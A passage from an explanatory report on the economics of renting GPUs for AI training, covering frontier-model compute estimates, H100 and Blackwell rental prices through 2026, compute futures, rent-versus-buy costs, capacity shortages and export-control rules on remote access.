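| Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini | 2025 | 512 H200s each | Not published in the report | Prime Intellect |
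| Trinity Large | 2026 | 2,048 B300s | Not published in the report | Prime Intellect |

Apart from GPT-4, all of these fit within the size a customer could book without a long-term contract, when capacity was available. Even much smaller clusters could be hard to get, as the Y Combinator startup that wanted 120 GPUs in 2025 found.

### The largest runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. As of mid-2026, the largest run it knew of was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most developers keep these figures secret, so Epoch AI infers them from budgets, hardware and comparisons with similar models. It labels several of its estimates speculative, including those for Grok 4, GPT-5, Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.

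The table below shows how many H100s each estimate implies for a 90-day run at 30 percent utilisation, whatever chips the developer used. The last column is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | H100s for 90 days | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9,100 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 14,000 | 142 |
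| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 65,000 | 143 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 217,000 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 29,000 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6,500 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1,800 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2,500 | 148 |

GPT-4 was at the frontier when it came out in early 2023, so the largest rented run was then about the same size as the largest run overall. Small developers who rent now use far less compute than the largest runs. Marin 32B was trained in the same summer that xAI released Grok 4, which took roughly 400 times as much compute. Even a full month on Trinity Large's cluster would supply less than 1 percent of Grok 4's training compute.

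A model can score close to a leading one with far less training compute. Five months after Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of it on less than a hundredth of the estimated compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on about an eleventh. The margins of error on the scores overlap in both cases. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are the least certain in the table, but an error of two or three times wouldn't close the gaps in compute. The 2,048 B300s used for Trinity Large could complete a training run the size of either Chinese model's in 90 days.

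This is partly because methods improve quickly. Epoch AI compared models' scores with their training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP one year would need about 1.7 × 10^25 the next, or 7,200 H100s for 90 days instead of 43,000. The estimate is an average over frontier models and applies to developers who know the latest methods.

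The largest runs also stopped growing for a time. GPT-5 used less compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than GPT-4.5 had. Transformer's explanation is that researchers had found ways to improve models with less compute and that OpenAI didn't have enough GPUs. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. With 200,000 H100s at 30 percent utilisation, such a run would take more than six months. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve users and run experiments.

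### Claude models under 10^26 FLOP

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records for capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These figures, which Anthropic released in December, put the frontier closer to what a renter can reach. They accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to OpenAI's proposal that labs agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training.

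Anthropic added that many of the models used "considerably less". The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). It doesn't include the experiments before the final run.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on the same post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26, and he thought Opus 5.5 probably had too. Those are the models a competitor would most want to match, so the disclosure doesn't show that the best model of 2026 stayed under that threshold.

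Outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute appear to have been too high. McCandlish said that people usually overestimate it. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing capacity, and halved the figure after the announcement. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, was 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the lower end now looks more likely than before. Epoch AI's forecasts may also be too high. It had projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, after the first, xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

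The GPU-hours needed for a given number of FLOP also depend on numerical precision. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, performs them 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit numbers would therefore need at most half the GPU-hours calculated above. Anthropic didn't give the precision, so 43,000 H100s for 90 days is better read as an upper estimate for a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP.

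A renter could get that much through a long-term contract. The 24,000 Blackwell GPUs of a 50-megawatt deal would reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over ten weeks at 30 percent utilisation. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 covers several times as many GPUs as such a run needs. Training a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 13,000 H100s or 5,800 Blackwell GPUs for 90 days. Either cluster would exceed the published booking limits, but 2,000 Blackwell GPUs, about what Lambda advertises, could finish the run in a little under nine months.

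Getting the same result from the same compute is harder. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If methods improve sixfold a year, a renter whose methods were a year behind would need about 6 × 10^26 FLOP to match a model that took Anthropic 10^26. That would take 260,000 H100s for 90 days, which is more than all of Colossus 1. So access to the latest methods can matter more to a small developer than access to GPUs.

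Finding better methods also takes a lot of compute. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. The 43,000 H100s for a run of 10^26 operations would have been about 2.5 percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. A customer who rents enough GPUs for one such run can make one attempt, while a frontier lab can test hundreds of ideas before choosing what to train.

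Reinforcement learning gives renters a cheaper way to build a capable model. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. A developer can therefore improve an open pretrained model a good deal without repeating pretraining, the most compute-heavy stage. Much of the reinforcement learning can also run on small groups of rented machines, as in RLBoost.

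Whether renters will stay this close depends on how large the next runs are. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. In that case, each new generation of rented GPUs would make a frontier-sized run easier to book. But Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would require 650,000 H100s for 90 days.

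## What a rented GPU-hour has cost since 2010

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 93 million H100-hours, so each extra dollar on the hourly price adds about $93 million to its cost. Since 2023, customers have paid from under $2 to more than $12 an hour for an H100, depending on the date, the seller and the length of the commitment.

### Price by chip generation

When Amazon began renting out GPU servers in 2010, one with two M2050s cost $2.10 an hour, or $1.05 per GPU. In 2023 it charged $98.32 for a server with eight H100s, or $12.29 per GPU. The hourly price of Amazon's newest GPU had risen almost twelvefold, but the H100 was far faster. A better measure is how much arithmetic a dollar buys:

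FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × 3,600 ÷ price per GPU-hour

The answer depends on numerical precision. The V100 introduced circuits that multiply 16-bit numbers about eight times as fast as the chip handles 32-bit ones, and AI training has relied on such circuits since. The M2050 and K80 had no faster 16-bit mode, so each has the same figure at both precisions.

| Date | GPU | Terms | Price per GPU-hour | FLOP per dollar, 32-bit | FLOP per dollar, 16-bit |
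|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | M2050 | Amazon, on-demand | $1.05 | 3.5 × 10^15 | 3.5 × 10^15 |
| 2016 | K80 | Amazon, on-demand | $0.90 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| 2017 | V100 | Amazon, on-demand | $3.06 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| 2020 | A100 | Amazon, on-demand | $4.10 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 2.7 × 10^17 |
| 2023 | H100 | Amazon, on-demand | $12.29 | 2.0 × 10^16 | 2.9 × 10^17 |
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contract | $1.70 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 2.1 × 10^18 |
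| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contract | $2.35 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| August 2026 | B200 | Amazon Capacity Block | $12.36 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 6.6 × 10^17 |

These are peak speeds, and a real run gets perhaps a third of them.

At Amazon's launch prices, a dollar bought about 5.6 times as much 32-bit arithmetic in 2023 as in 2010, a gain of 14 percent a year. Nearly all of that gain came before 2017. For 16-bit arithmetic, the gain was about 82-fold, or 40 percent a year. The 16-bit rate describes AI training better, but it includes a one-time jump when developers moved to the new 16-bit circuits. In the six years between the V100 and the H100, 16-bit FLOP per dollar only doubled. The next big gain came from cheaper sellers. In October 2025, an H100 on a one-year contract provided about seven times as many FLOP per dollar as one at Amazon's launch price.

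The purchase cost of a given computing speed has fallen at a similar rate. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a trend to the prices of data-centre GPUs and finds that the cost of a given 16-bit speed falls by about 30 percent a year. The 82-fold rental gain is equivalent to a fall in cost of 29 percent a year. At the lowest precision each chip supports, purchase cost falls by 41 percent a year, because every new number format brings another jump in speed.

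Newer chips don't always give more computation per dollar. At the Capacity Block rates that AWS listed in August 2026, a dollar bought 7.6 × 10^17 FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic on an A100, which Amazon had introduced in 2020, but 6.9 × 10^17 on an H100, 6.6 × 10^17 on a B200 and 5.8 × 10^17 on a B300. Customers paid extra for the newer chips to finish sooner. Matching one H100 takes more than three A100s, so an equivalent A100 cluster is larger and has more parts that can fail, and the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode.

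### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis publishes two price series for the H100. One is the range for one-year contracts, which covers the middle half of the market and assumes that the customer prepays 25 percent. The other is a composite of prices from across the market, including the hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives both, in dollars per GPU-hour:

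| Period | Composite | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 5.78 | 2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | 2.10–2.70 |

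In late 2023 H100s were scarce, and customers who couldn't commit for a year paid most of the scarcity premium. The composite price was more than double the contract price. As neoclouds installed more GPUs and competed to rent them out, the composite price fell by 57 percent in about two years, and the middle of the contract range fell by 43 percent, to $1.70 per GPU-hour.

Contract prices then began to rise sharply. According to SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts passed $2 by late January 2026, rose another 15 to 20 percent by the second half of February, and were on course for a similar rise in March. The middle of the range reached $2.35, 38 percent above October. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier, when the chip was new.

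The composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.90 from August 2025 to March 2026, even though on-demand H100s had sold out by February.

By October 2026, rents had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported these figures from an analysis by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used Ornn's index of GPU rental prices. Even the A100 cost more than at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis had found that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose 32 percent between January and March, so most of the H100's increase probably came early, while prices for the newer chips kept rising. That comparison is rough because Ornn and SemiAnalysis measure different parts of the market.

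The latest figures for Blackwell chips are higher still. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B200 at $9.52 an hour and a B300 at $10.85 in late November. H100 and H200 prices both rose that week.

### Why the forecast collapse didn't happen

In 2025 most of the industry expected H100 prices to keep falling as Blackwell GPUs arrived. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit FLOP per second as an H100, so a customer who can get either should pay no more than about 43% of the B200's price for an H100. Financial analysts used similar reasoning to criticise cloud companies for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years, arguing that the chips would lose their value much sooner.

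The B200 started out cheap, at $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 on Ornn's index, as reported by Tunguz, a venture investor. If prices were proportional to speed, as the forecasters assumed, an H100 was then worth about $1.02 an hour, yet one-year H100 contracts cost more than twice that. Six weeks later the B200 had reached $4.95, or about $2.18 for each H100's worth of speed. The gap between the two chips' prices for the same speed closed mainly because the B200 became more expensive.

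The forecasts depended on customers being able to switch to Blackwell chips, which were in short supply. Demand had grown faster than expected. SemiAnalysis attributes the growth to open models, image and video generators, and large numbers of AI agents working through long tasks. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter. Most of the new demand was for running models rather than training them, but both draw on the same supply of GPUs. The H100 also remained good value for some training, so customers had reason to keep renting it.

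Supply also fell short. By early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier, respectively. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected to earn enough. Others hurried to order hardware before prices rose, which pushed prices up further. The AI labs also renewed their contracts for older GPUs, which kept those GPUs off the market.

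SemiAnalysis predicted in April that rents were more likely to rise than fall, and the October figures supported that prediction. Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9 to 143 percent higher than a steady loss of value over six years would imply. Rents could still fall later if Blackwell and its successors become plentiful, because the H100 would then have to compete with chips that do the same work with fewer machines and less electricity.

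### Amazon's increases

ITPro and the Miami Herald reported two Capacity Block price increases in 2026, about 15 percent in January and 20 percent in July. Together they raised the price of a server subject to both by 38 percent. Prices for one-year H100 contracts also rose 38 percent between October and March.

The H100's rate rose more slowly, from $3.933 per GPU-hour in March 2025 to $5.191 in August 2026, or 32 percent over 17 months. AWS may have changed it again in the revision scheduled for October.

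### Why one chip has many prices

In the second half of 2026, an H100 could cost any of the following:

| Price per GPU-hour | What the customer gets | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | Average of completed rentals at neoclouds | Mid-October |
| $3.38 | Median posted on-demand price | August |
| $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised on-demand prices | Mid-October |
| $4.72 | Amazon Capacity Block, London or Tokyo | August |
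| $5.19 | Amazon Capacity Block, United States | August |
| $5.20 | Google calendar booking | September |

The spread was wider in 2025, when Google's average on-demand price of $12.70 was more than seven times the price of a one-year contract.

Commitment and the hyperscalers' higher margins each explain much of the difference in price. The price also depends on the server and the GPU's memory. AWS rents the H200 in two kinds of server, at $5.97 and $6.865 per GPU-hour in Ohio, and charges 50 percent more for an A100 with twice the memory.

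BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* (2026) reports that the prices on providers' websites rarely match what customers pay, because large customers negotiate discounts.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two hourly prices from the same week, a $2.74 average for completed rentals and a $3.53 median for advertised ones, which is 29 percent higher. The outlet points out that the two figures cover different sellers and dates, so the difference isn't a discount that any one customer received.

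### How the indexes work

An index publisher reduces all these prices to one number, and its choices affect the result. For its composite, SemiAnalysis continuously gathers prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers. It calculates one hourly price for each provider, then takes an average weighted towards the hyperscalers. It rejects implausible jumps, and if a provider's data goes missing, it reuses the last price for a while so that the gap doesn't move the index. For the H100, it also gradually phases in each new result from its contract survey. These rules keep the composite steady and help explain why it was so slow to reflect the shortage of 2026.

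The one-year contract series comes from SemiAnalysis's survey of buyers and sellers, so it appears only monthly and depends on what they choose to report.

Ornn's index follows the spot market, which reacts faster but accounts for much less of the spending. Silicon Data, a startup, publishes indexes of hourly rental prices for H100s and B200s. The research firm AIMultiple takes a median of medians of posted prices from 69 providers, so that no large company dominates. Akash Network, a GPU marketplace, quotes AIMultiple's August 2026 results as $3.38 for the H100, $4.47 for the H200, $6.22 for the B200 and $7.98 for the B300.

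S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service has long published reference prices for oil and gas, joined them in late 2026. It publishes daily US prices for the same four chips, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible machines. Separating the two avoids one source of confusion, but neither figure covers the contracts that AI labs sign.

### Compute futures

Several exchanges want to offer futures on GPU rents, which are contracts that fix a price now for rental at a later date, so that companies can protect themselves against price changes. As of early December 2026, no GPU rent futures had begun trading on a major futures exchange.

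CME Group (2026), which runs some of the largest futures exchanges, announced in August that it would launch contracts on October 5, based on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, about one GPU for a month, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). When the contract ends, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the index, and no GPUs change hands.

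Suppose a startup expects to rent 64 H100s for a month next summer and buys 64 contracts at $2.74. If the index has risen to $3.74 by then, the startup receives 64 × 730 hours × $1, or $46,720, which covers the extra rent. Futures would make the price more predictable, but they wouldn't shorten the wait for GPUs, and they protect a customer only to the extent that its provider's prices move with the index.

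The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, was not convinced that the market was ready. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that buyers and sellers set most prices in private deals, that a few dominant companies may have a lot of pricing power, and that prices vary widely by provider, region and contract. The agency asks how to stop a cloud company from moving an index by changing its own posted rate, and whether traders should be able to bet on a price calculated from data that the agency can't inspect.

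According to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), Andrawes Bahou, the head of Compute Desk, told the regulator that indexes based on short-term rentals were open to manipulation because the market is small and cheap to influence. His company publishes a rival index and plans its own futures with Nodal Exchange, so he isn't neutral. But Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, also says that connected companies in a thinly traded market could rent to each other to create an impression of demand. DRW, a trading firm that backs Silicon Data, plans to trade the futures based on Silicon Data's indexes.

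CME missed its October date. On November 4 it agreed to another 60 days of review, on the condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, citing the Financial Times, reports that trading can't start before early 2027. Bautzer (2026) wrote in August, in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, but in November 聯合新聞網 listed Kalshi among the companies with plans for one.

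The delay may matter even to small customers who never trade futures. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* argues that lenders have no market price for judging what GPUs will earn in later years. They therefore prefer to lend against five-year contracts with large customers, which leaves few GPUs for short rentals. If a neocloud could lock in future rents on an exchange, a lender might finance a cluster without such a contract.

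### Renting or buying

The choice between renting and buying depends mostly on how much of the time a customer will use the GPUs. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) cites price guides that put a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026. These figures are rough because server makers seldom publish prices.

Take $285,000, the middle of that range, and assume that power, space and repairs cost $40,000 a year. Over three years, the owner spends $405,000 whether or not the server is busy. The following table shows how much of that time the owner has to use the server for buying to be cheaper:

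| Rent per GPU-hour | Break-even use, server worthless after three years | Break-even use, server resold for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | Never | 85% |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | 82% | 62% |
| $3.38 (median on-demand, August 2026) | 57% | 43% |
| $5.19 (Capacity Block, August 2026) | 37% | 28% |

At most of these prices, renting is cheaper than buying for a university group that uses its server a third of the time. Buying is cheaper for a company that keeps a server busy day and night, unless it can get a contract as cheap as those of late 2025. A customer on a one-year contract pays for idle hours too, so the percentage in the contract rows is the share of the three years that the customer would spend under contract.

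The table leaves out interest, staff and the network for a large cluster, all of which make buying more expensive. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* puts the break-even point for an H100 at 18 to 24 months of continuous heavy use. Under the assumptions above, that corresponds to rents of about $2.60 to $3.28 an hour, close to market rates in autumn 2026.

The owner also bears the risk that prices will change. Someone who bought H100s in October 2025 could have rented them more cheaply at the time, but by the next March the purchase looked sensible. The resale value also depends on future prices. Newer servers aren't yet much cheaper for the same speed. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) uses a quotation of $600,000 for a system with eight B200s, including networking. That is about $33,000 for each H100's worth of 16-bit speed, 7 percent less than for the H100 server.

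### The price of a training run

Epoch AI's example of a typical rented run, 1,000 H100s for two months, uses 1.44 million GPU-hours. It costs $2.4 million at the October 2025 contract price, $3.4 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour and $7.5 million at Amazon's US rate of $5.191.

The lower prices require a long contract. A developer who rents 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour owes about $20.6 million, and the two-month run costs $3.4 million only if the developer has a use for the GPUs in the other ten months. Someone who needs them for fewer than about 165 days a year would spend less at Amazon's higher rate, if the blocks are available. The closest Amazon booking to this run, two blocks of 512 GPUs for nine weeks, would cost about $8 million.

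To estimate what a published model cost to train, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the run's FLOP to GPU-hours and multiply by an hourly price. They assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips as fast as the H100, those ranges give a cost of $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Any single dollar figure for a training run therefore depends heavily on utilisation and price, which the developer may not have published. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on the same chips at 30 percent utilisation, a price rise from $1.70 to $2.35 per GPU-hour raises the cost from about $159 million to $220 million.

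These figures cover only the final run. Before it, a developer pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI's data, compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies:

| Company | Research compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
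| MiniMax | $141 million | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. If the share of research compute spending that they and OpenAI put into final training runs is typical, a company that spends $3.4 million on a final run will spend between $15 million and $35 million on research compute in total.

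That range is only a guide, because it comes from just three companies and the training costs are estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 percent. Shares of spending also differ from shares of computation, because GPUs sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

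The extra cost applies to renters as well as owners. MiniMax did all of its research on cloud services, and Z.ai appears to have rented most of its research compute. Companies also pay for salaries and for serving users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training its models.

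## Who gets to rent: queues, commitments and legal limits

A customer who can afford the going rate for GPUs may still not get any. When demand exceeded supply in 2026, providers raised prices, but they also chose among the customers willing to pay, favouring those who signed longer contracts, paid more in advance or already spent a lot with them.

The length of a contract can matter more to a provider than the hourly rate. Suppose a provider has 1,000 H100s free. One customer offers $3.00 per GPU-hour for two months, and another offers $2.35 for a year. The first deal brings in $4.3 million and the second $20.6 million. A series of short contracts at $3.00 would bring in more over the year, but only if the provider kept finding customers and the price held. The year-long contract removes that risk, and the provider can use the contract to borrow money.

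### The shortage of 2023

By April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were limiting access to GPU servers. IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can’t keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023) summarises The Information's reporting. Naveen Rao, who ran the AI software firm MosaicML, said the wait at the large clouds was months long. An engineer at a venture-capital firm said nobody could get servers without an existing contract or paying in advance. Lambda, Runpod and Crusoe were nearly full, and Lambda planned to spend all of the $44 million it had recently raised on GPUs.

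The Information reported that Microsoft was also rationing hardware among some of its own teams, to keep enough for Bing's new chatbot and the AI tools it was about to add to Office.

The shortage eased as providers installed more GPUs, and by 2025 a customer could get hundreds within days.

### Minimum orders and idle GPUs in 2026

Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. By March it was nearly impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time, and by April the clusters due to open before late summer were booked too.

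In late April The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their own teams and bigger customers. Smaller firms, including startups backed by Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, had to compete for the rest at higher prices. Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture-capital firm General Catalyst, sent founders a survey asking whether they could get compute.

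During the same shortage, Microsoft required customers who wanted Blackwell GPUs to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, or 8.76 million GPU-hours, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026). That would cost about $36 million at $4.08 an hour, the price of a Blackwell chip on Ornn's index that month. At 30 percent utilisation, 1,000 B200s could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. Under Microsoft's terms, the Y Combinator startup that wanted 120 GPUs for two months in 2025 would have had to pay for about 50 times as many GPU-hours as it needed.

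Microsoft also gave priority to the 1,000 or so companies that spent the most on its cloud, and it could withdraw GPUs that a customer left idle for a few hours. Customers had a reason to hold on to idle GPUs, because they might not get them back. Exame cites a Cast AI report that found that 95 percent of the GPU capacity reserved by thousands of organisations was going unused. Cast AI sells software for cutting cloud waste, so it benefits from a high figure, and the labs that were trying to get more GPUs can't have been leaving most of theirs idle. But even a much lower figure would mean that hoarding made the shortage worse. The withdrawal rule discourages hoarding but can hurt teams that train in bursts, which may lose their servers while they study the results of one experiment and prepare the next.

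The neocloud CoreWeave began asking smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). For 512 H100s at $2.35 per GPU-hour, that raises the commitment from $10.5 million to $31.6 million. J.J. Kardwell, chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, said that other customers had already claimed the electrical power available through 2026, so providers couldn't quickly add enough capacity to end the shortage.

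### Paying in advance

Cloud providers often wanted as much as 30 percent of a multiyear contract upfront, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, in line with what Archera's Aran Khanna described. Some also wanted a guarantor who would pay if the startup couldn't. A startup may fail well before a three-year contract ends, leaving the provider to find another customer, perhaps at a lower price. Evan Conrad, chief executive of San Francisco Compute, compared the change to a landlord switching a monthly tenant to a five-year lease and asking for a year's rent in advance.

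Amazon's Capacity Blocks still required no long commitment, but the customer had to find a free one.

The largest buyers prepay too. Microsoft agreed to pay the neocloud Nebius nearly $7 billion upfront, about 40 percent of a five-year contract worth up to $17.4 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). Microsoft owes the full amount whether or not it uses the GPUs. The payment helps Nebius build the clusters, so it adds to the supply as well as moving Microsoft up the queue, whereas a startup's deposit on GPUs that are already running only moves the startup up the queue.

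A signed deal doesn't guarantee a cluster, and a developer that books capacity in an unfinished data centre has to wait for the builder to finish. Arcee, which trained Trinity Large on rented B300s, later secured money and computing capacity from an infrastructure company, but the deal collapsed when the company's data centre fell behind schedule. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, told the Journal that companies had cancelled some announced projects and built others much smaller than promised.

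### Shortages at the top

Anthropic and OpenAI are the customers that cloud providers least want to lose. Digital Today, summarising a report by The Information, says providers limited smaller customers' access to GPUs as demand from Anthropic and other large developers rose. It compares this with early 2023, when providers prioritised their own needs and OpenAI's.

Even so, neither lab had enough. Before Anthropic leased Colossus 1, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Meta for capacity, but Meta declined for the time being. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Journal that she spent much of her time looking for compute available soon. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free GPUs for other products.

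Companies that own their GPUs have to ration them internally. Their researchers don't need a contract or a deposit, but they still depend on a manager's decision. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep-learning research at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was that it wanted more GPUs, and that Nvidia's chief executive sometimes told him they were already sold. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, it cut his team's share of compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI.

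### Shared clusters and overbooking

Venture-capital firms can help startups past these barriers because they have money, a credit record and many startups to share a cluster. Some, including Y Combinator, have reserved clusters or guaranteed payments. General Catalyst was considering a shared pool and negotiating with providers on behalf of its startups. At the AI investment firm Radical Ventures, David Katz leads a small team that tracks available GPUs and has negotiated billions of dollars of compute deals over five years. He sometimes tells providers about a startup before Radical has decided to invest, so that capacity will be ready if it does.

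Pooling is financially attractive if the cluster stays full. An investor who rented Microsoft's minimum of 1,000 Blackwell GPUs for a year could give eight startups 120 GPUs each for two months at a time, serving 48 startups over the year. At $36 million for the year, the cost would be about $745,000 per startup. If only half the places were filled, it would double to about $1.5 million. The investor also has to decide which startups go first, so a startup that leaves a cloud company's queue may still have to wait for its investor's GPUs.

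Other companies commit to more compute than they need. Instinct, which makes an AI assistant, had just raised $1 billion, but its chief executive, Noah Shinn, said he had struggled over whether to buy enough compute for 100 million users before they arrived. A startup can go bankrupt on the payments if it buys too much, or be unable to serve its customers if it buys too little. Companies with excess compute can resell it, but only in the quantities and for the dates they have left over.

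### Renting across borders

Some customers can't legally rent the GPUs they want. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and about 20 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to chips going to any other country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Since January 2026, BIS has offered case-by-case review of H200 sales to China, according to its *News and Updates* (2026), but Blackwell chips remain off limits.

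BIS had advised that a cloud company renting out computing capacity wasn't exporting anything, because it shipped no hardware, software or technology to the customer. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a B200 could therefore use one in Malaysia over the internet. Freshfields was still advising clients in July 2026 that US export controls didn't generally prohibit this (*Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

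ByteDance planned to use this route on a large scale. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company would use about 36,000 B200s there through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm. At 30 percent utilisation, these chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Claude Opus 4. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, while Aolani's existing equipment was worth roughly $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Aolani had been renting H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. Nvidia said that the export rules allowed such clouds "by design". The reports describe initial payments by ByteDance or its partners but don't establish how many of the B200s ever ran.

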